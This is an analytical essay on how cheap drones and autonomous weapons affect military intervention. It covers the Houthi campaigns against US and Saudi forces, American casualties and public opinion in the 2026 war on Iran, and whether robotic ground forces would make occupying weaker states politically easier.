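At first the US Navy only shot down incoming weapons, often using missiles worth $1 million to $2 million against attacks that cost $10,000 to $20,000. In January 2024 the United States also began limited strikes on launchers and radars, but Johnsen thinks these did little to deter the Houthis. The Houthis' capacity was limited, though. They announced five phases of escalation up to July 2024, and ACLED, which collects data on conflicts, judges that the last two were largely rhetorical. Their last documented attempt to attack a merchant ship before the next American campaign was in December 2024, shortly before a ceasefire in Gaza.

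On 15 March 2025 Trump ordered a much larger campaign, Operation Rough Rider, to restore freedom of navigation. US forces carried out more than 1,100 strikes in just over seven weeks. The Houthis shot down at least seven Reapers, worth more than $200 million in total. The Navy also lost two F/A-18 jets at about $67 million each. One rolled off an aircraft carrier that was turning to avoid a Houthi attack, and the other failed to land properly. Estimates put the cost of the munitions at over $1 billion and the cost of the whole operation near $2 billion. Bilmes (2025) counts American military activity around Yemen over the whole fiscal year and estimates a cost of $2.76 billion to $4.95 billion.

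Most of the $2 billion went on the bombing itself, since the lost aircraft account for less than a fifth of it. The munitions cost about $900,000 per strike. Cheaper weapons such as LUCAS could reduce that cost, and the Houthis could not prevent this.

The strikes killed several Houthi officials, including a drone commander, and dozens of civilians at an oil terminal, but American intelligence agencies concluded that the campaign had caused only "some degradation". In May the two sides agreed through Oman that the Houthis would leave American ships alone and the United States would stop bombing. The Washington Institute notes that the Houthi spokesman repeated the group's threat against Israeli shipping within hours. The Washington Examiner's *Yemen, the unfinished business America ignores at its peril* (2026) reports that the Houthis sank two more merchant ships, the Magic Seas and the Eternity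 C, in July 2025 and stopped their attacks only in October, when a new ceasefire took effect in Gaza.

According to The Jerusalem Post, American officials told The New York Times that Trump ended the campaign because of its cost and the danger to personnel. The Houthis had come close to hitting an F-16 and an F-35, and according to The New Arab's *Yemen's Houthis nearly shot down advanced US F-35 jet*, commanders feared American casualties. The loss of a Reaper every week seems to have worried them less. If so, a campaign flown entirely by drones might have lasted longer. JINSA's *Trump ditched Israel with surprise Houthi truce* cites two Iranian officials who said that Iran, which was then negotiating with Washington over its nuclear programme, had persuaded the Houthis to stop.

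### Harming an intervener and defeating one

The Houthis could not stop American aircraft from bombing them, but they survived, and achieving the American goal would have taken more than the United States was willing to commit. Johnsen argues that the group wins "by not losing", as it did in six wars against Yemen's government before 2011. He thinks the United States could defeat the Houthis on the ground, but only after months of fighting and significant casualties that neither Biden nor Trump would accept. Drones had made it easier to bomb the Houthis, but not to remove them from power.

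A weak state that wants an intervener to leave may only need to survive, if the intervener has limited aims. Trump could give up on protecting other countries' ships with little political damage. A government that believes its own survival is at stake would have more reason to keep fighting, whatever the exchange ratio.

The Houthis govern millions of people, receive weapons from Iran and control a coast next to one of the world's busiest shipping routes. Few other armed groups have all these advantages. Al-Shabaab has shown no comparable ability to strike distant targets, and the American campaign against it has grown. Cheap drones have so far raised the cost of attacking some weak opponents much more than others.

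### Saudi Arabia's second war with the Houthis

Saudi Arabia had more to lose than the United States because the Houthis could reach its cities and oil plants. It started bombing the Houthis in 2015, expecting to win in six weeks, and stopped after a truce in 2022. Michael Ratney explains in CSIS's *The Houthis Enter the Iran War and Everything Gets Worse* (2026) that Saudi leaders wanted to stay out of the 2026 war on Iran because Iran and its partners could hit oil facilities, desalination plants and cities. Such attacks were especially dangerous for a kingdom trying to attract tourists and foreign investors.

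The deterrent failed in July. Yemen's Saudi-backed government said an Iranian airliner that had landed in Sanaa, the Houthi-held capital, carried members of Iran's Revolutionary Guards and military equipment. On 13 July forces allied with Saudi Arabia bombed the runway at Sanaa airport to stop another flight. Hours later the Houthis attacked Abha airport in Saudi Arabia with dozens of missiles and drones, according to Human Rights Watch's *Strikes Endangering Civilians in Yemen and Saudi Arabia* (2026).

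The bombing of the runway resembles the preventive attack in Fearon's model, in which a strong state uses force before its opponent grows stronger. The spread of weapons can therefore provoke an intervention, even if the same weapons would have deterred it after they arrived. The risk is greatest while a weak state is still acquiring them.

On 20 July the Houthis declared an embargo on Saudi shipping in the Red Sea. Saudi Arabia had been sending about 80% of its oil exports that way since Iran closed the Strait of Hormuz. *As US steers clear of Yemen fight* (Lister, 2026) reported in September that the Houthis had captured a stretch of the Red Sea coast. By October Yemen's government had announced a ground offensive with 100,000 troops, according to *Yemen government launches major ground offensive as Houthis advance on Taiz* (Ben Ari, 2026). *Houthis say hit two Saudi ports in response to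 coalition strikes* (Al-Monitor, 2026) reports that in November the Houthis struck the tallest tower in Riyadh's financial district, wounding 11 people, and that a projectile hit the port of Jazan.

Retaliation on this scale has not made Saudi Arabia stop, and a weak side that can hurt its enemy may still suffer far more itself. The coalition bombed the port of Hodeidah in late November and Ras Isa a few days later. On 30 November the Houthis announced a proposal for a ceasefire that would reopen ports and airports on both sides, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Houthis offer ceasefire proposal to Saudi Arabia*. By then the recent fighting had displaced 364,000 people in Yemen, according to a UN figure quoted in Semblen's *Saudi coalition and Houthis trade attacks*.

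The United States has mostly kept out. Its truce with the Houthis still held in August, and it did not join the naval coalition that Saudi Arabia set up to protect shipping. The weapons that nearly brought down an F-35 may be one reason. Ratney emphasises that Trump did not want a second front, which could have raised oil prices before the midterm elections. The Houthis also chose targets that limited the number of their enemies. One container alliance was planning to send more ships back through the Red Sea even as the Houthis ordered vessels out of Saudi ports, according to The DeepDraft's *Houthis Order Ships Out of Saudi Red Sea Ports* (2026).

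### How far can drones spread?

Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli argued in 2016 that few states could wage drone warfare effectively. An advanced drone needs engineers who can combine sensors, communications and weapons, as well as trained crews, bases, satellite links and analysts to find targets. A poor state might buy the aircraft but be unable to build the organisation needed to operate it.

A 2022 study by Antonio Calcara and four co-authors examined the wars in Libya, Syria and Nagorno-Karabakh and disputed the idea that drones had revolutionised war. It found that drones did well where air defences were weak or badly run. Against a competent defender they were easy to find, jam and shoot down, so the side with more skill and better supporting forces still had the advantage.

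Armies once had to choose between a few accurate weapons and many inaccurate ones. The political scientist Michael Horowitz, who has worked on military technology at the Pentagon, argues that commercial manufacturing, precise navigation and AI now allow even less wealthy states and armed groups to have weapons that are accurate, numerous and cheap enough to lose. He calls this "precise mass". An attacker with such weapons can succeed even if the defender stops most of its drones.

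Ukraine offers evidence for both positions. Its Turkish-made Bayraktar drones destroyed Russian vehicles early in the 2022 invasion, but became much less useful once Russia had organised its air defences. Most of Russia's one-way drones failed, as Calcara and his co-authors would expect. But they were still Russia's cheapest way to hit a target, and it launched more of them in the last four months of 2024 than in the previous 23 months combined.

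Neither Russia nor Ukraine is a typical weak state. Russia mass-produces Shaheds in its own factories with Chinese components, and Ukraine has a large engineering industry and foreign support. The Houthis are a better test of whether poor fighters can do the same. They fly one-way drones over long distances, but Johnsen says they depend heavily on Iran for ballistic missile parts, targeting data and officers. In Senate testimony in May 2026, Cooper said the group was cut off from Iranian weapons. Two months later it was attacking airports and tankers, so either it had stockpiles and workshops of its own or supplies were still getting through.

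The Houthis, a poorly equipped movement, shot down at least seven American Reapers in seven weeks, which supports the sceptics' view that large reusable drones are vulnerable. A state with good air defences could presumably do better. In July 2026 the Houthis said they had also shot down a Saudi-operated Bayraktar, according to DeCamp's *Yemeni Forces Down Saudi Drone After Exchange of Strikes* (2026).

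A lack of software is unlikely to hold back poorly funded fighters. *The LLM Mirage* (Gupta and Reddie, 2026) describes how Ukraine runs small AI models on hardware about 14 times less powerful than a top-end data-centre chip. These models are about a thousand times smaller than the smallest large language models, so restricting advanced chips would do little to keep them out of weapons.

Georgetown Security Studies Review's *From Sling and Stone to Autonomous Drone* warns against assuming that cheap technology favours the poorer side. Drones give insurgents some advantages, because insurgents can accept more errors than a democracy can and a state has more buildings and officials to attack. But drones also make it easier for the state to watch smuggling routes and find people who depend on hiding. In the late nineteenth century, some French strategists thought that cheap torpedo boats would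 make Britain's expensive battleships obsolete. Navies responded with fast-firing guns and a new kind of warship, the destroyer. Cheap interceptors may similarly counter one-way drones, although nobody yet knows which side will adapt faster.

Gilli and Gilli focus mostly on advanced drones, and Calcara's group focuses mostly on winning battles. Horowitz's argument also covers the damage a weaker side can do without winning. A country that lacks everything needed to operate a Reaper can still send fifty simple drones at a port. That may deter an intervener with a minor interest at stake, but it is unlikely to stop one that is determined to win.

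### More countries that can intervene

The spread of drones can also lead more states to intervene. When General Khalifa Haftar attacked Tripoli, the Libyan capital, in April 2019, the United Arab Emirates supported him with Chinese-made armed drones, and Turkey backed the UN-recognised government with Bayraktar drones. In 2020 Turkey also sent air defences, jamming equipment and Syrian fighters, and by June Haftar's forces had retreated from western Libya. Turkey left most of the danger on the ground to Libyans and Syrians. Drones alone did not win the war. They helped most after Turkey had weakened Haftar's air defences, which fits the argument of Calcara and his co-authors.

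In Ethiopia's civil war, rebels from the northern region of Tigray advanced towards the capital in 2021. The government attacked their columns and supply lines with drones from foreign suppliers that reportedly included Turkey, Iran and the UAE, and the rebels withdrew to Tigray in December. The drones probably helped, but the government had also recruited large numbers of new soldiers and militia. Supplying drones let foreign states influence the war without sending an army.

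Sudan's army and a paramilitary group, the Rapid Support Forces, have both had outside suppliers since they went to war in April 2023. The army has received Iranian and Turkish drones. UN experts said allegations that the UAE was arming the paramilitaries were credible, but the UAE denies them. In May 2025 the army blamed the paramilitaries for drone attacks on Port Sudan, its wartime capital, hundreds of kilometres from the front.

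These cases suggest that cheaper weapons do not simply restore the balance between strong and weak. Turkey could intervene in Libya without anything like the American fleet. Its drones protected the country's weak government, while the UAE's helped a general trying to overthrow it. A weak state without a foreign supplier may now face more countries able to attack it or arm its rebels.

### Do riskless wars drive the weak to attack civilians?

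In *The Paradox of Riskless Warfare* (2002), Paul Kahn argued that soldiers have a right to kill one another because each threatens the other, and that this justification weakens if one side takes no risk. He also predicted, as Gartzke does, that an enemy that cannot reach the soldiers fighting it will attack other people instead.

Several attacks fit this prediction. In December 2009 a suicide bomber killed seven CIA personnel at a base in Khost, Afghanistan, that supported the drone campaign in Pakistan. In a recorded message he called for revenge for the Pakistani Taliban leader Baitullah Mehsud, whom an American drone had killed. In 2010 Faisal Shahzad tried to set off a car bomb in New York's Times Square, and when he pleaded guilty he cited drone strikes among other American actions. In January 2020 Al-Shabaab raided an airfield used by American forces at Manda Bay, Kenya, killing a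 soldier and two contractors, after American strikes in Somalia reached a new peak in 2019.

But armed groups also attacked civilians when soldiers were within reach, and before armed drones existed. Al-Qaeda bombed two American embassies in 1998 and killed almost 3,000 people on 11 September 2001. A study of Pakistan by Patrick Johnston and Anoop Sarbahi linked drone strikes to fewer terrorist attacks in the areas struck, though it mostly measured violence inside Pakistan rather than revenge attacks abroad.

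The Houthis also fit the theory poorly. They attacked merchant ships before the United States bombed them, and continued when American warships and pilots were within range. In 2026 they fired at Saudi airports, ports and refineries while fighting Saudi-backed troops on the ground. Their first attack on an airport followed an attack on one of their own, and they announced the embargo on Saudi shipping as a response to a Saudi blockade. This looks more like retaliation in kind and an attempt to hurt the Saudi economy than a response to a lack of soldiers to fight.

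The weapons may also explain why civilians become targets. A one-way drone that flies to fixed coordinates is better suited to hitting an oil terminal than to hitting a moving column of troops. An armed group with such drones would have reason to use them against cities and infrastructure even if its enemy sent an army.

Kahn's reasoning is more convincing about bases. Cooper testified that Iran's partners launched more than 350 attacks on American troops and diplomats in the 30 months before the 2026 war. During that war, a drone killed six American service members at a port in Kuwait. These attacks had several motives, including the war in Gaza, so they are not clear evidence that riskless war causes retaliation. But they show how often an enemy can strike the people who are still within its reach despite automation, such as Reaper ground crews. An intervener that wants to protect them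 has to keep buying interceptors.

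## Did few American deaths make the 2026 war on Iran politically cheap?

By late August 2026, six months after the United States and Israel attacked Iran, 18 American service members had died in the war. The same number died in the 1993 Battle of Mogadishu, after which the United States left Somalia. In July 2026, about two-thirds of Americans said the Iran war had not been worth fighting, and in November President Trump's party lost both houses of Congress. If voters reacted mainly to deaths among their own soldiers, Trump should have lost little support over a war with so few.

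### From the first strikes to the blockade

The 28 February attack killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and more than 40 other leaders. Iran struck back at American bases in the region and closed the Strait of Hormuz, through which about 20% of the world's oil normally passes. By mid-April the war had killed more than 3,000 people in Iran and more than 1,900 in Lebanon, according to KTVU's *US blockade of Iranian ports and coasts begins Monday, CENTCOM confirms* (2026).

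A ceasefire on 7 April stopped most of the fighting, but peace talks in Pakistan failed within a week. Trump then announced a naval blockade to stop Iran from exporting its own oil while restricting other countries' exports, according to Axios' *Trump announces naval blockade on Iran after peace talks collapse* (2026).

On 17 June the United States and Iran signed an interim agreement. According to *7 in 10 Americans Say Iran War Not Worth Fighting* (Smeltz and El Baz, 2026), Iran would dilute its highly enriched uranium under international supervision. The United States would let Iran export oil and would help plan how to raise at least $300 billion to rebuild the country.

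The agreement held for about three weeks. On 7 July Iran hit three merchant ships on a route near Oman that the US military oversaw. American forces then bombed Iranian targets nightly for nearly two weeks, and Iran fired at neighbouring countries that host American troops (Toropin, *U.S. troops killed recently were moved from the Iran war death toll*, Associated Press, 2026). The agreement expired on 17 August without a permanent deal (*US-Iran 60-day ceasefire agreement expires with no permanent deal in sight*, Scripps News, 2026).

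By 3 December the blockade had redirected 163 ships, and Iran claimed that several tankers had hit mines in the strait that week, according to CBS News' *Iran claims more tankers hitting sea mines in Strait of Hormuz*. Trump wrote that the United States was beating Iran "without even using major force".

### How much of the war did machines fight?

Published figures do not seem to break down American attacks by drone, missile and crewed aircraft. The United States used one-way drones from the first day, when it first used the LUCAS drone in combat. But aircrews also flew throughout the war, some in tankers that refuel other planes in flight, and the blockade depends on crewed warships.

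AI may have increased the number of attacks. CBS News' *Tehran denounces U.S. for using AI in strikes* reports that Iran's ambassador to the UN claimed in November that American forces had used AI to plan and carry out about 2,000 attacks in four days. That would be about 500 a day, compared with about 21 a day in the 2025 American campaign against the Houthis. But Iran has an interest in making the campaign against it look reckless, and a large air force with a target list prepared in advance might reach a similar rate without AI.

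The war is a test of how voters react when a rich state attacks from a distance and loses few people. It cannot show whether drones made Trump more willing to attack, because he also had bombers and cruise missiles. In June 2025 he sent crewed bombers against Iran's nuclear sites.

### How eighteen Americans died

Fox LA's *Pentagon updates casualties* (2026) describes each of the deaths up to 21 August.

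| Date | Event | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March | Drone strike on a port in Kuwait | 6 |
| 1 March | Attack on an air base in Saudi Arabia | 1 |
| 12 March | Crash of a refuelling aircraft | 6 |
| 1 July | Helicopter crash in the Arabian Sea | 1 |
| 17 July | Missile and drone attack on an air base in Jordan | 3 |
| 19 July | Disposal of a downed drone in Iraq | 1 |

Thirteen of the 18 American deaths came in the first 40 days. None of the 18 was on a bombing mission over Iran. Iranian attacks on places where Americans were stationed killed ten, one died while destroying a downed drone, and seven died in aircraft accidents.

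Replacing every bomber with a drone might have saved the six people on the refuelling aircraft, since one-way drones launched from nearby ships or bases need no refuelling. It would not have directly protected the others. The three soldiers who died in Jordan belonged to air defence units, which defend against drones and missiles. Of the 757 Americans injured by late August, 587 were in the Army and 64 in the Air Force.

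The United States could protect some of these people only by moving them away. In October the military quietly reduced its presence at posts in the Middle East because of attacks and threats by Iran and the Houthis, according to CBS News' *U.S. reduces troop footprint in Mideast as indirect talks with Iran continue*.

The July deaths led to a dispute over how the Pentagon counts casualties. On 21 July its public database listed 18 dead and 482 wounded in the Iran war. The next day it showed 14 dead and 420 wounded. By 26 July the database listed the other four deaths, along with 207 wounded, under a new heading called "Overseas Operations". A Pentagon spokesman blamed "temporary data disruptions" and denied that anyone was hiding the toll, which Trump had put at 18.

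A separate category makes some sense, because the White House had declared the first operation over on 5 May and the administration claimed legally that the earlier hostilities had ended. But the Pentagon had announced two of the deaths in Jordan as part of its mission against the Islamic State, and Central Command had stopped giving reporters casualty updates. If officials did want to obscure the deaths, they presumably thought voters would care about even four.

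### Money, missiles and petrol

The Pentagon first put the cost of the war at $25 billion and later at $29 billion. In June CSIS, a Washington think tank, estimated $34 billion to $42 billion, including deployments, munitions, fuel and lost or damaged equipment. That is roughly $250 to $320 for each of about 133 million American households.

The war also used up weapons that the United States cannot replace quickly, even with more money. Telhami, in *Tracking Opinion on Iran War*, notes that American military leaders have warned of serious shortages of offensive and defensive munitions. The head of US European Command said he had too few destroyers with advanced air defences and had to choose between defending the American homeland and Israel.

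Most voters noticed the price of petrol more than either of these costs. In early November it was 40% higher than before the war (Gioino 2026, *Trump admitted the Iran war and gas prices hurt Republicans*). A household that used to spend $200 a month on petrol would pay $80 more for the same amount. After four months, the extra spending would equal the highest estimate of the household's share of the military cost.

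A government can put off paying for missiles by borrowing, but drivers pay higher fuel prices at once. Caverley argues that the median voter tolerates expensive wars because richer people pay most of the tax. Higher fuel prices, however, hurt poorer households more, since they spend a larger share of their income on fuel. When Iran closed the strait, it raised fuel prices for ordinary voters, and neither automation nor borrowing could shift that cost away from them.

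The war cost the Gulf states more. In October the International Monetary Fund expected Saudi Arabia's economy to shrink by 3.3% in 2026 and the region's economy by 4.8%.

### A war without a rally

Telhami's University of Maryland poll found in early February that 21% of Americans supported starting a war with Iran. *War with No Rally-Round-the-Flag* (Ramsay and Gallagher 2026) reviews the polls from the first two months of fighting. Support for the attack ranged from about 41% to 50% in the first days, fell to the 30s in most polls after the first week, and was 31% in one poll by 20 April.

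Support may therefore have doubled when the war began, though it never reached a majority. The pollsters asked different questions, so the size of the increase is uncertain. Many Republicans probably accepted the war once Trump had started it. His approval rating was 41% just before the attack and 39% when the ceasefire began, whereas George H. W. Bush's rose by 30 points after the victory over Iraq in 1991.

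After five months and 18 American deaths, the war on Iran was about as unpopular as the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan had been after years of fighting and thousands of American deaths. In July, Smeltz and El Baz found that 68% of Americans thought the Iran war had not been worth its costs, and 31% thought it had. In 2012, 67% thought the war in Iraq had not been worth its costs, and the same share thought this of the war in Afghanistan.

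Casualties alone cannot explain the war's low support. By the July count, 642 Americans had been killed or wounded. Mueller's equation for Korea predicts 74% support at that level, but a poll released on 29 July found 30%. The equation predicts support that low only after more than 400,000 casualties. But Americans largely supported the Korean War when it began and never supported this one, so the comparison is weak evidence of how casualties affect support for a war that starts out popular.

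### Why was it so unpopular?

Trump did little to prepare the public. In the first week or so, 62% of Americans said the administration had not clearly explained its reasons, and only 27% thought it had tried hard enough at diplomacy first. But people who already opposed the war may have criticised everything about it. In one early CNN poll, 60% disapproved of the attack and 60% said Trump had no clear plan, so the two questions may have measured much the same attitude.

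Party loyalty clearly mattered. In April, 89% of Democrats, 66% of independents and 20% of Republicans opposed the war. Trust in Trump differed by only a point or two between questions about nuclear weapons, military force and relations with adversaries, perhaps because people were giving their general opinion of him. Democrats and Republicans differed by more than 50 points on whether the Iran war had been worth it, compared with 13 points for Afghanistan and 27 for Iraq in 2012.

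This helps explain why there was no rally and why support stayed near 30%. But it does not explain why 76% of independents said in July that the war had not been worth its costs. Republicans also had doubts. In April, 54% wanted a deal to end the war as quickly as possible.

Journalists usually blamed petrol prices for the war's unpopularity. Ramsay and Gallagher disagree, because majorities opposed the war before prices had risen much. Rising prices may still have kept the war from gaining support later. By May, 86% of Americans said the war was bad for their cost of living.

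Many people also doubted the war would succeed. In the first two days, 56% thought a long conflict was likely, and about a week later 71% expected it to last for months or longer. By late July, only 16% said the United States had won or was winning. The share who saw Iran's nuclear programme as a critical threat was the same as in 2023, although destroying the programme was one of the war's stated aims.

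This fits Gelpi, Feaver and Reifler's argument that people tolerate a war they expect to win. But in a March Pew poll, 54% of Americans said the war was going at least somewhat well and 59% called it the wrong decision, so at least 13% opposed the war even though they thought it was going fairly well.

American deaths are the weakest explanation for the war's unpopularity. CNN's early poll, which found 60% disapproval, ended on 1 March, the day of the Kuwait strike. The deaths in July may have had some effect. Trump's approval rating had been flat for months but began to fall again in late July, after several soldiers had died. In Telhami's polls, the share of Americans who wanted the war to end immediately rose from 52% on 17–19 July to 57% on 20–26 July.

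Telhami attributes the change to talk of escalation, though its effect is hard to separate from that of the news of the deaths. Part of the change also came from undecided people taking sides, as the share who answered "I don't know" fell from 22% to 16% and support for further military action rose from 24% to 27%.

Americans did worry about possible future deaths. In a March poll, 33% favoured air strikes on military targets in Iran, but only 12% favoured sending troops to fight there. The pollster asked about troops last, after several milder options, which may have widened the gap. Still, majorities opposed ground troops in every poll that Ramsay and Gallagher reviewed. Fighting from a distance probably made the war less unpopular than an invasion would have been.

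Iranian deaths seem to have mattered to some Americans. In late July, 36% of Americans and 58% of Democrats thought the United States should be responsible for paying Iran for the damage. Three in four Americans reacted badly to Trump's threat that "a whole civilization" would die if Iran refused an agreement.

Opposition to the war formed too early for prices or casualties to have caused it. Distrust of Trump and his failure to make a case for war are more likely reasons. Prices then rose and the war had no visible end, so people had little reason to change their minds.

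### Did public opinion change any decisions?

Public opinion did not stop Trump from starting the war. He attacked less than three weeks after the poll that found 21% in favour. In July he resumed the bombing although about half the public wanted the war to end and only a quarter supported continuing to use force.

One possible explanation is that voters restrain presidents so little that reducing American deaths has no effect on their decisions to go to war. Another is that Trump accepted the unpopularity because he expected a short war with few American deaths. He kept saying it would be short, and his raid on Venezuela eight weeks earlier had been over in a day. If he had expected thousands of deaths, he might have decided differently. We can't tell from one war which explanation is right.

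Trump said he would not send ground troops, which fits the idea that expected deaths still restrain presidents. In July 65% of Americans opposed using troops to overthrow Iran's government. But 56% of Republicans supported it, so he was not simply following his own voters. Iran has more than 90 million people, and an invasion would have been a huge undertaking regardless of public opinion. Trump also threatened at one point to seize Kharg Island, the centre of Iran's oil industry, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. That would presumably have required troops.

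The April ceasefire matched what the public wanted. In mid-March two-thirds of Americans preferred to end the war quickly, even without achieving all its goals. But Trump was also trying to reopen the strait, so he had another reason to stop.

Public opinion was only one possible reason Trump called off a large attack he had threatened in the summer. Telhami reports that the Saudi crown prince had urged him not to go ahead, because another round of fighting could devastate the Gulf economies. Munitions were short, and the midterm elections were approaching. By the Associated Press's count, Trump had announced a halt to strikes at least eight times since April, but more strikes followed.

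The best evidence that the election affected Trump's decisions is his October promise not to attack Iran again before the vote. The price of Brent crude, the international oil benchmark, fell to about $103 a barrel, according to CBS News' *Iran's Houthi allies kill 3 in strike on Saudi airport*. Two weeks later, after Iran said it had attacked more ships, it reached $112, the highest since May. Trump accused Iran of trying to raise oil prices before the election. Whether or not he was right, he clearly thought Iran could hurt him politically without killing any Americans.

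### The November elections

On 3 November the Democrats won control of both the House and the Senate. ABC News' *Vance blames Iran war for Republicans' midterms defeat* (2026) projected that they would gain seven Senate seats and reported that 34% of voters called the war "crucial" to their vote. *Vance says the Iran war cost Republicans the midterms* (Scribner, 2026) quotes Vice President JD Vance as writing, "The reason we lost is the war".

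Other Republicans blamed the economy. Bolt (2026) argues in *Here's What a Review of 50 Midterm Polls Reveals* that the economy mattered more than Iran. About three-quarters of voters rated the economy as either not good or poor, and they were frustrated by more than petrol prices, according to ABC News' *Voter frustration about the economy went beyond gas prices, Voter Poll shows* (2026). The two explanations overlap because the war raised fuel prices. But Trump's tariffs also made goods more expensive, and a president's party usually loses seats in midterm elections anyway.

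NBC's exit poll, reported in Thies (2026), *Iran War Was ‘Crucial Or Major’ Factor For 3 In 4 Voters*, gives some idea of how far party loyalty protected Republicans. In the poll, 63% of voters said that attacking Iran was the wrong decision, but 16% of those voters voted Republican anyway. This group made up about 10% of all voters and nearly a quarter of those who voted Republican. The poll cannot show how many others the war drove away, because people who would have voted Democratic anyway may also have named the war as a reason.

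Even if the war lost Republicans the election, Trump bore only part of the political damage. He cannot run for president again, and the candidates who lost had not ordered the attack. He agreed with Vance about the defeat but said he would make the same decision again, according to Inquisitr's *Trump says Vance was right on midterms but would choose Iran war* (2026). A president in his last term may risk his party's seats, and this form of moral hazard exists whether or not the military uses drones.

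After the vote Trump said the war was at a "status quo" but warned that the military was "locked and loaded", according to CBS News' *Trump says U.S. keeping Iran war at "status quo"*. He had kept his promise to hold off on large-scale strikes until after the election, but a month later he still had not resumed them and was arguing that the blockade made them unnecessary.

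## Would autonomous forces change the answer?

The United States killed Iran's supreme leader on the first day of the war, yet Iran was still fighting nine months later. Drones, missiles and bombers can kill leaders and destroy equipment, but they can't hold ground, police a city or protect a new government from its rivals. Even capturing Nicolás Maduro took about 200 special forces troops on the ground in Caracas.

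Most of the soldiers that rich states have lost in weak countries died while trying to control those countries. About 140 American service members died in Iraq between the invasion in March 2003 and President Bush's announcement on 1 May that major combat was over. By the end of 2011 the total was almost 4,500, so about 97% of the deaths came after the United States had beaten the Iraqi army.

Occupation also takes many people. The US Army's 2006 counterinsurgency manual suggests at least 20 soldiers and police, including local ones, for every 1,000 inhabitants. Iraq had about 25 million people in 2003, which implies a force of 500,000, but the occupiers never had 200,000 foreign troops there. By the same ratio, Iran, with more than 90 million people, would need at least 1.8 million, more than the entire active American military.

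Autonomous ground forces could let a state occupy a country with machines, which drones have not done. Drones make a threat to keep bombing more believable, but not a threat to invade. Autonomous ground forces could make both threats more believable, so they might change a government's willingness to intervene far more than the Reaper drone did.

### Robots at the front in Ukraine

Ukraine has probably gone furthest in replacing soldiers on the ground with robots. Its ground robots completed about 112,000 supply and evacuation missions from January to early September 2026, according to UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine’s Ground Robots Complete 112,000 Logistics and Evacuation Missions in 2026*. Monthly missions rose from 7,511 in January to 25,143 in August, about 800 a day, according to Meanwhile in Ukraine's *Ukraine’s ground robots are becoming a manpower strategy* (2026).

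Armed robots have also taken part in attacks. In Operation Vivaldi, a Ukrainian campaign in the Donbas, they broke into Russian positions and cleared the way for infantry, according to The Cipher Brief's *How Ukraine's Ground Robots Are Changing the Battlefield* (2026). *Ukraine just sent 28 armed robots at Russian lines with zero soldiers* (Axe, 2026) describes a robot-only assault that Russian drones defeated. Axe doubts the defeat matters much, because Ukraine is building ground robots by the tens of thousands and the next attack might succeed.

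Ground robots are easy to destroy. Ukraine's Ministry of Defence says Ukrainian drones struck more than 3,000 Russian ground robots between January and mid-September 2026 (*More than 3,000 russian UGVs struck by drones*, 2026). The claimed total had passed 4,000 by late November, but the Ukrainian General Staff's count for the whole war was only 3,213 (Vivdych, *Ukraine says it hit over 4,000 Russian ground robots in 2026*, 2026). The larger count may include every hit and the smaller only confirmed losses. Ukraine also says the losses are forcing Russia to use soldiers and armoured vehicles for supply runs again.

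Livingstone (2026), in *‘We don’t have infantry’*, described Ukraine's front line as "increasingly held by machines", but holding a front line is much simpler than holding a city. Most civilians have left the front, so a machine can treat almost anyone approaching from the other side as an enemy. At a checkpoint in an occupied city, nearly everyone who approaches is a civilian. Occupiers also have to search homes, arrest people, settle disputes and persuade residents to report insurgents. Translation software could already help a robot question a driver, but no army seems to have handed such work to machines.

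Many armed ground robots still depend on a person to fire them. In 2025, for example, a Ukrainian battalion trained with the Rys Pro, a vehicle with a remotely controlled machine gun. Autonomy is more advanced in the air. By 2023 at least 16 countries had produced drones that circle over an area before crashing into a target, and the makers of several advertised that their drones could find targets without human help. Governments rarely disclose whether their forces use that function in combat.

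Robots could reduce an occupying army's casualties long before they could run an occupation. Roadside bombs killed many American soldiers in Iraq and Afghanistan, and supply runs are the most common job for Ukraine's robots. But the political benefit might be small. If robots halved casualties, Mueller's equation for Korea implies that support for the war would be only about 5 percentage points higher, and Sidman and Norpoth's estimate for Vietnam implies a gain of about 1 point.

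### How many people does a machine need?

In 2011 a Predator or Reaper patrol reportedly needed up to 170 people, partly because watching an area around the clock took several aircraft and several shifts of staff. The newer LUCAS drones need far fewer people, but their crews only have to launch them, not bring them home or watch a village for weeks.

Autonomy could reduce the number of people needed by letting one team serve several machines. Suppose, for illustration, that 20 of the 170 people steer the aircraft and its cameras, 100 analyse images and manage the mission, and 50 launch, land and repair the aircraft. The table shows what happens if software lets a team serve ten patrols instead of one.

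| Work that ten patrols share | People per patrol | Patrols that 17,000 people can run |
|---|---|---|
| None | 170 | 100 |
| Steering | 152 | about 112 |
| Steering, image analysis and mission management | 62 | about 274 |

Software that just flies the aircraft reduces staffing only slightly. Most of the reduction comes from software that analyzes the video, the kind of work Project Maven began to automate in 2017. A government could then cut its budget, or keep the same staff and watch nearly three times as many places. The remaining 50 people per patrol include ground crews at bases within range of enemy attack, so autonomy would mostly remove jobs that were already safe.

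Remotely controlled ground robots would protect soldiers, but they wouldn't reduce the labour needed if each robot had its own operator. An occupation of Iraq on the scale the manual recommends would still take 500,000 people, though most could sit in another country. If robots were autonomous enough for one person to supervise ten, and each could do one soldier's work, 50,000 supervisors would be enough. The robots would also need repairs, and one mechanic for every ten robots would put another 50,000 people inside Iraq, where insurgents could attack them.

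### Wars with fewer witnesses

Riley Simmons-Edler and three co-authors think that autonomous weapons will make it politically easier to invade or intervene in weaker states. In *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research*, they assume that these weapons will comply with basic military ethics and kill no more civilians than soldiers do. They consider this assumption optimistic, but use it to show that the danger does not depend on the machines making mistakes. The danger grows as the machines improve, because a government that loses fewer soldiers faces less anger at home.

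They also worry about secrecy. Soldiers see what happens in a war, and some later talk to journalists, investigators or their families. If machines do most of the fighting, fewer people will know about a secret campaign, and war crimes will be easier to hide. Leaders may also hear less about failures and overestimate what their weapons can do. The American government already discloses very little about its strikes in Somalia and Yemen.

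Simmons-Edler and colleagues would ideally ban weapons that decide to kill. Because they doubt that states will agree, they propose that no state send autonomous weapons into combat without a meaningful number of its own people on the battlefield. Under their proposal, manufacturers would not design weapons to fight where no friendly soldiers are present, and armies would not create units made up only of machines. They also want independent observers in the command centres and detailed public reports on how the weapons perform.

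Requiring soldiers on the battlefield goes further than requiring a person to approve each attack. That person can be thousands of miles away and in no danger, so the approval rule does little to discourage a war. The soldiers' presence would keep some of the political pressure against going to war.

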